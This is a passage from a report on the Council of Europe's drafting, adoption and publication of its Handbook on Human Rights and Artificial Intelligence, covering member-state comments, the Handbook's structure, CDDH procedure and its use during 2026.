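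Czechia had a related concern about a later section of the draft, which listed national security, national defence, and research and development as areas outside the scope of the Framework Convention. Czechia feared that readers would think authorities could act without restriction in matters of national security. It proposed adding a sentence saying that such activities must still comply with international law, particularly the European Convention and the Charter.

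The group's final text, in the Council of Europe's *[DRAFT] Handbook on human rights and artificial intelligence* (2025), drops the phrase that Switzerland objected to. It says instead that member states must align their rules on AI with "their obligations" under the two treaties, which avoids implying that every state has ratified both. It adds that the two treaties also set standards "in areas that are not covered by the Framework Convention", and for states that have not joined it. This meets Czechia's concern in general terms, though the paragraph does not mention national security. A footnote refers to the section that Czechia wanted to change.

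The version in Switzerland's comments also stated that neither the European Court nor the committee that monitors the Charter had yet dealt with AI's impact on human rights. This was doubtful, because in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) the Court had ruled on the use of facial recognition against a protester. The statement does not appear in the October text.

Germany wanted the Handbook to give more attention to AI's benefits. In February, the Handbook's stated purpose was to help officials apply human rights standards to "AI-related challenges". Germany suggested "challenges and opportunities" in its March comments, which appear in the Council of Europe's compilation. The group settled on the neutral phrase "the use of AI".

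The Conference of INGOs and the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions also commented on both drafts. The Conference's March contribution was about thirteen pages long, including the passages it reproduced from the draft, while Germany's, the longest from a government, was about nine. The reports on the fourth and fifth meetings do not record which proposals the group accepted. The changes in the introduction are consistent with what Switzerland, Czechia and Germany asked for, but other members may have made the same requests during the meetings.

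### The final meeting

The group began its meeting of 7–9 October 2025 with democratic processes, the only sector it had not yet examined. In April it had given Kastranta guidance on the content and put off choosing a title until it could see the text. The agenda specified "elections and referendums", but the final title is "Democratic Processes".

The group scrutinised the section on democratic processes less than any other. It went through only one meeting, although it is about seven pages long in the published Handbook, at least as long as any other sector's. The group made some amendments to it. The sections on justice, healthcare and social services had gone through three meetings, and those on law enforcement, immigration, education and employment through two.

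The group then made further changes to the rest of the draft and adopted the whole text to send to the CDDH. The Council of Europe's report on the meeting records no dissenting opinions.

The Secretariat still had to edit the text in consultation with the chair and the rapporteur. The version attached to the report, dated 3 November, refers readers to a glossary in "Appendix [x]", but its table of contents lists no appendix.

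### What the Handbook contains

The published version, the Council of Europe's *CDDH Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is about 70 pages long and has four parts. After the introduction, Part 2 defines an AI system and explains terms such as autonomy, transparency and explainability. The definition covers systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, and excludes simpler software that only follows rules written by people.

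Part 3 sets out the legal principles that apply in every sector, such as proportionality. It also covers three issues that arise throughout public administration: discrimination, privacy and data protection, and effective remedies. It ends with the section on business.

Part 4 takes up more than half of the Handbook. It covers the administration of justice, law enforcement and public security, immigration and border control, democratic processes, healthcare, social services and welfare, education, and labour and employment. Each section starts with the main uses of AI and then discusses the relevant rights. The sections on democratic processes and education also include separate passages on business.

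The section on immigration and border control is about four pages long. In the March 2025 draft, the sector included visas, asylum, expulsion, interpretation and the assessment of evidence. The draft explained that the right to private life also protects foreigners within a state's jurisdiction. A government may restrict that right only if the measure has a clear legal basis, is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim, and does not discriminate. The draft applied this test to fingerprints, iris scans and facial recognition, citing the European Court's 2008 judgment in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* against the blanket retention of biometric data.

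The draft then discussed a system that screens travellers by combining police, intelligence and border data. If the system wrongly links someone to a terrorism watchlist, that person could be questioned, refused entry or arrested, and may not know they are on the list. As a safeguard, a trained officer should check whether each automated result is relevant, without relying on automation.

One change to the immigration section probably came from the expert hearings. The November outline listed the right to a fair trial (Article 6 of the European Convention) among the rights relevant to immigration. Three months later, Ana Beduschi told the group that Article 6 does not cover immigration decisions. The March draft instead listed the right to an effective remedy (Article 13), along with private life and non-discrimination. All three have headings in the published section.

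The outline had also included the ban on torture and inhuman treatment, and the principle of non-refoulement, which forbids states from sending people to a country where they would face such treatment or persecution. Neither has its own heading in the published section, although an incorrect automated risk assessment could contribute to an unlawful return.

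## How did the group report to the Steering Committee, and what happened to its text?

The CDDH-IA could not issue the Handbook itself, so in October 2025 it sent its draft to the CDDH. The CDDH had followed the drafting from the start but, judging by the reports on its plenaries, gave the group instructions only once, in June 2025, and those concerned procedure.

### The reporting line

The group recorded its decisions in meeting reports and adopted the reports itself. The Secretariat included them in the papers for the next plenary, where the chair, Alfonso Brezmes, summarised the results in person and the CDDH could respond. After each plenary, the CDDH sent an abridged report to the Committee of Ministers.

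In November 2024 the CDDH added a second channel by appointing Tim Kolk, the group's vice-chair, as its thematic rapporteur on human rights and AI. Kolk was to link the CDDH and its drafting group with other Council of Europe bodies working on AI, and to attend those bodies' meetings at important moments. His role was separate from that of Sofia Kastranta, who was drafting the Handbook. In June 2025 Kolk told the CDDH that other committees were preparing a draft recommendation on AI, equality and discrimination, and draft guidelines on generative AI and freedom of expression.

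At its last meeting, the group noted that gender equality had been relevant to its work and recalled the passages on it in the draft. CDDH procedure then required its chair, Brezmes, to fill in a Thematic Form on Gender Equality and send it to Philippe Wery of Belgium, the CDDH's rapporteur on the subject. A group may also conclude that the subject hardly affects its work, as one studying two protocols to the European Convention did in 2025. Wery spoke to the November 2025 plenary about how the drafting groups had dealt with gender equality, but the Council of Europe's report on that meeting does not mention the CDDH-IA's form.

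### The plenaries of 2024

The CDDH discussed the group's future work at its 100th plenary, in Helsinki on 25–28 June 2024, three months before the experts first met. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the CAI, spoke about the new Framework Convention and the unfinished HUDERIA method. According to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report of the 100th meeting* (2024), members then considered the Handbook in light of the CAI's work and noted that other Council of Europe bodies were working on AI or planned to.

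In December 2023, the CDDH had made the Handbook subject to the CAI's results. Now that the treaty was complete, the CDDH could have applied that condition by narrowing the project or dropping it. The abridged report mentions no proposal to do so, and the group continued under its original mandate.

Brezmes gave his first report at the 101st plenary, on 25–29 November 2024, ten days after the group's second meeting. By then the group had chosen the Handbook's intended readers, legal basis and first seven sectors. According to the Council of Europe's report on the plenary, the CDDH took note and welcomed the progress. The report records no objection to these choices. Members could therefore have objected to the group's approach before Kastranta presented any text.

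During the same week, Brezmes also briefed the CAI, which was meeting in Strasbourg on 26–28 November. He told its members that their work had inspired the group and would continue to, and that the Handbook would be ready by December 2025. He described it as guidance for member states and encouraged companies to use it too, although the group had named only officials and policymakers as its intended readers. The Council of Europe's report on the meeting records thanks from the CAI but no questions or advice.

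### The instructions of June 2025

At the 102nd plenary, on 25–27 June 2025, Brezmes reported on the third and fourth meetings. The group was about to send its draft to other Council of Europe committees. The CDDH welcomed the group's progress and told it to ask those committees whether its approach was consistent with their own work on AI, and to have them invite their observers to comment in writing.

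The CDDH was prepared to delay the Handbook if the answers revealed a problem. In November the group was to advise the CDDH whether more time was needed to make the text consistent with the work of as many committees as possible. In 2020 the Bureau had worried mainly about duplication, but by 2025 the concern was that several committees might give governments conflicting advice. The CDDH was checking for this only after the group had drafted almost every section.

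The second instruction meant that organisations outside the CDDH-IA could now comment if they were observers to another committee, such as the CAI. It is not clear how many did so. The Council of Europe's report on the October meeting mentions proposals from observers and from other Council of Europe bodies, but does not separate the group's own observers from those of other committees. It also does not record what the committees answered about consistency. The group did not ask for more time.

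At the June plenary, the CDDH also discussed whether its drafting groups should hold public consultations. Members wanted any consultation to be meaningful and proportionate, but feared that a strict policy would be inflexible and raise false expectations. They asked the Secretariat for criteria instead. The CDDH amended the Secretariat's draft in November 2025 but postponed a decision. It adopted the criteria at its next regular plenary in mid-2026, when the Handbook was already in print.

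### The plenary of November 2025

The CDDH held its 103rd plenary in Strasbourg on 24–27 November 2025. Brezmes presented the draft, and the committee went through it paragraph by paragraph. Members had a compilation of written comments, and some made further proposals during the meeting.

It is unclear how much the CDDH changed the Handbook. The Council of Europe's report on the plenary says that members took the proposed amendments into account, but does not list any that they accepted. At the same meeting, the CDDH adopted a study on impunity for serious human rights violations "with certain amendments", a phrase that does not appear in its decision on the Handbook. This may mean the CDDH changed little, although the Secretariat may simply have worded the two decisions differently.

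The introduction in the online edition, the Council of Europe's *Handbook on Human Rights and AI*, still contains the group's solution to the objections from Switzerland and Czechia. The sectors were a subsection of Part 3 in October but form Part 4 of the published Handbook. The online edition also calls its Part 2 page "Glossary", whereas the group had planned in its draft to put a glossary in an appendix. The Secretariat could have made either change while editing.

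The only disagreement on record came from Türkiye, whose representative told the plenary that her government had reservations about the use of the concept of gender in the text. The report does not specify the objection or the passages concerned. Türkiye had taken part in the drafting, and the group's report on its final meeting records no dissent.

The CDDH did not include the reservation in the Handbook "due to the nature of the Handbook". The report does not elaborate, but the CDDH probably reasoned that a state needs to record a reservation when a text might commit it to something. In a treaty, a reservation can exclude or modify a state's obligation under a particular provision. The Handbook creates no obligations, so Türkiye had none to exclude, and a note of its position would have done little to help officials in other countries apply the law.

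Someone who reads only the Handbook will therefore not learn that a government objected to part of it. The objection is also missing from the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report of the 103rd meeting* (2025), the version prepared for the Committee of Ministers. It appears in the full meeting report, along with Türkiye's disagreement with the conclusions of the impunity study.

The CDDH then adopted the Handbook and sent it to the Committee of Ministers for information. The abridged report calls the same text the "Manual", which is closer to the French *Manuel*.

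### What "for information" means

The CDDH can send a text to the Committee of Ministers for different purposes. One is possible adoption, which the ministers' deputies decide on. In June 2024, for example, the CDDH sent them a draft recommendation on protecting human rights in crises.

The CDDH sent the Handbook to the Committee of Ministers for information, so the text was complete once the CDDH had adopted it. The Committee could take note of it without approving its contents. The abridged report lists the Handbook under "Items for decision by the Committee of Ministers", but the CDDH had not asked for a decision on it. The CDDH did want a decision on the impunity study, which it sent for information "and possible further action" on the recommendations.

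The choice affects how much weight an official can give the Handbook. It has the backing of the CDDH, in which all member states are represented, but its title page describes it as a CDDH handbook, and nobody can cite it as the Committee of Ministers' position. The Handbook also states in its introduction that it does not predict how future cases will turn out.

The Committee of Ministers could have adopted the Handbook, as it did the CDDH's toolkit on crisis measures, which the CDDH was calling a Committee of Ministers toolkit by June 2024. The CDDH gave no reason for treating the Handbook differently. Adoption by the ministers would have given the Handbook more authority, but it would also have let governments reopen the text, and Türkiye would probably have raised its objection again.

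### The end of the group

After adopting the Handbook, the CDDH concluded that the CDDH-IA had fulfilled its terms of reference. The group had finished about a month before its deadline.

The drafting group on impunity had also held five meetings and completed its text, but the CDDH kept it going with the same members. That group's terms of reference provided for further work if the Committee of Ministers wanted it. In March 2026 the ministers' deputies decided how to follow up the impunity study, and the group now has until 30 June 2027 to finish. The CDDH-IA had no task left because its one-sentence mandate covered only the Handbook.

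This leaves nobody clearly responsible for keeping the Handbook up to date. The group's outlines had left subjects such as taxation, housing and the environment for possible future editions, but the reports on the November 2025 and mid-2026 plenaries mention no plan for a second edition. A handbook on AI may become outdated quickly as the technology changes and the European Court decides new cases.

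At the November plenary, Kolk raised the related question of whether the CDDH still needed a rapporteur on AI. The report on that meeting does not record an answer. The report on the next regular plenary describes what several CDDH representatives told members about other committees, but includes nothing from an AI rapporteur.

In November 2025 the CDDH set up another drafting group, the CDDH-TE, to write two reports, one on the European Court's own use of new technologies and one on new trends in the cases brought before it. The group first met on 11–13 May 2026, and the experts it heard included Jan Spoenle, who had also advised the CDDH-IA. Both reports are due by the end of 2027. They will not update the Handbook's guidance for governments, because their subject is the Court.

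### Publication and use in 2026

The adopted text first appeared as an addendum to the plenary's report, which the Council of Europe's *103rd meeting of the Steering Committee for Human Rights* (2025) links to. The Council of Europe printed a laid-out edition in April 2026 and also produced a French one.

The Secretariat had told the November plenary that it would prepare an online version in which readers could move easily between sections. This should suit the Handbook, because an official working on welfare, for example, needs both the welfare section and the general rules on discrimination, privacy and remedies. The Secretariat presented the finished platform at the 104th plenary (30 June–3 July 2026).

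The platform's language menu offers English and French. There is no sign of a translation into any other language, although many of the officials the platform is meant for don't work in English or French. The CDDH regularly asks members to tell the Secretariat about translations of its texts, and its crisis toolkit has a Polish version.

The toolkit also had a launch event, but there is no record of one for the Handbook, or of any training course built around it. At its 104th plenary, the CDDH heard from the Council of Europe's HELP programme, which trains judges, lawyers and other legal professionals in human rights, but the Council of Europe's report on the discussion does not mention the Handbook.

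The same report records no response to the Handbook from the Committee of Ministers, though it describes the deputies' decisions on the impunity study, which had reached them at the same time. The CDDH had sent the Handbook only for information, so the lack of a response does not suggest that the ministers disapproved of it.

The known uses of the Handbook are by the CDDH itself. At its November 2025 plenary, the CDDH adopted comments on a Parliamentary Assembly recommendation about AI and migration. The comments, which the Council of Europe (2025) published with the meeting report, describe the Handbook's purpose and refer to its section on immigration and border control. The CDDH adopted them before it reached the Handbook on its agenda, so they describe what the Handbook "will" cover.

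In the second example, from mid-2026, Eerik-Niiles Kross, chair of the Parliamentary Assembly's legal affairs committee, discussed several subjects with the CDDH, including AI in migration management and warfare. One delegation recalled that the Handbook examined AI in particular sectors of public administration. The Handbook could help with migration, but it has no section on national defence.

By early December 2026, no government, court or scholar was known to have relied on the Handbook, and there was no published criticism of it. Eight months is a short time for a court to cite a new guide or for an academic article to appear. Officials may also consult it without saying so publicly, which would make its main intended use hard to trace.

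### The new technology committee

The Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), which took over the CAI's work on 1 January 2026, is the body best placed to use the Handbook. Under the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025), CDNET coordinates the organisation's intergovernmental work on new technologies. It promotes the Framework Convention and is developing further guidance on HUDERIA, including guidelines for buying AI systems.

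Neither the terms nor the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) on CDNET's first plenary mentions the Handbook. The plenary took place on 15–17 April 2026, the same month as the printed edition. Members spent much of the meeting on HUDERIA. They heard about plans for an online tool and for a training academy on its use in health, and several organisations applying for observer status said they used or drew on the method. The Handbook recommends HUDERIA to officials in every sector, so CDNET could have pointed HUDERIA's users to the Handbook for human rights law.

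The two bodies have personal links. CDNET elected Sofia Kastranta, who had drafted the Handbook, to its Bureau and chose Schneider as vice-chair. To coordinate work on technology, it also appointed representatives to six other Council of Europe committees, including those for education and crime, but not to the CDDH.

CDNET may still take up the Handbook through two projects. It must complete a study of trends in AI that affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law by 30 June 2027, and a survey of other committees' current work on AI and new technologies by the end of 2027. A coordination group within the Council of Europe is collecting other committees' initiatives for the study. The survey may be less likely to cover the Handbook, because it is limited to current work and the CDDH has finished its work on the Handbook.
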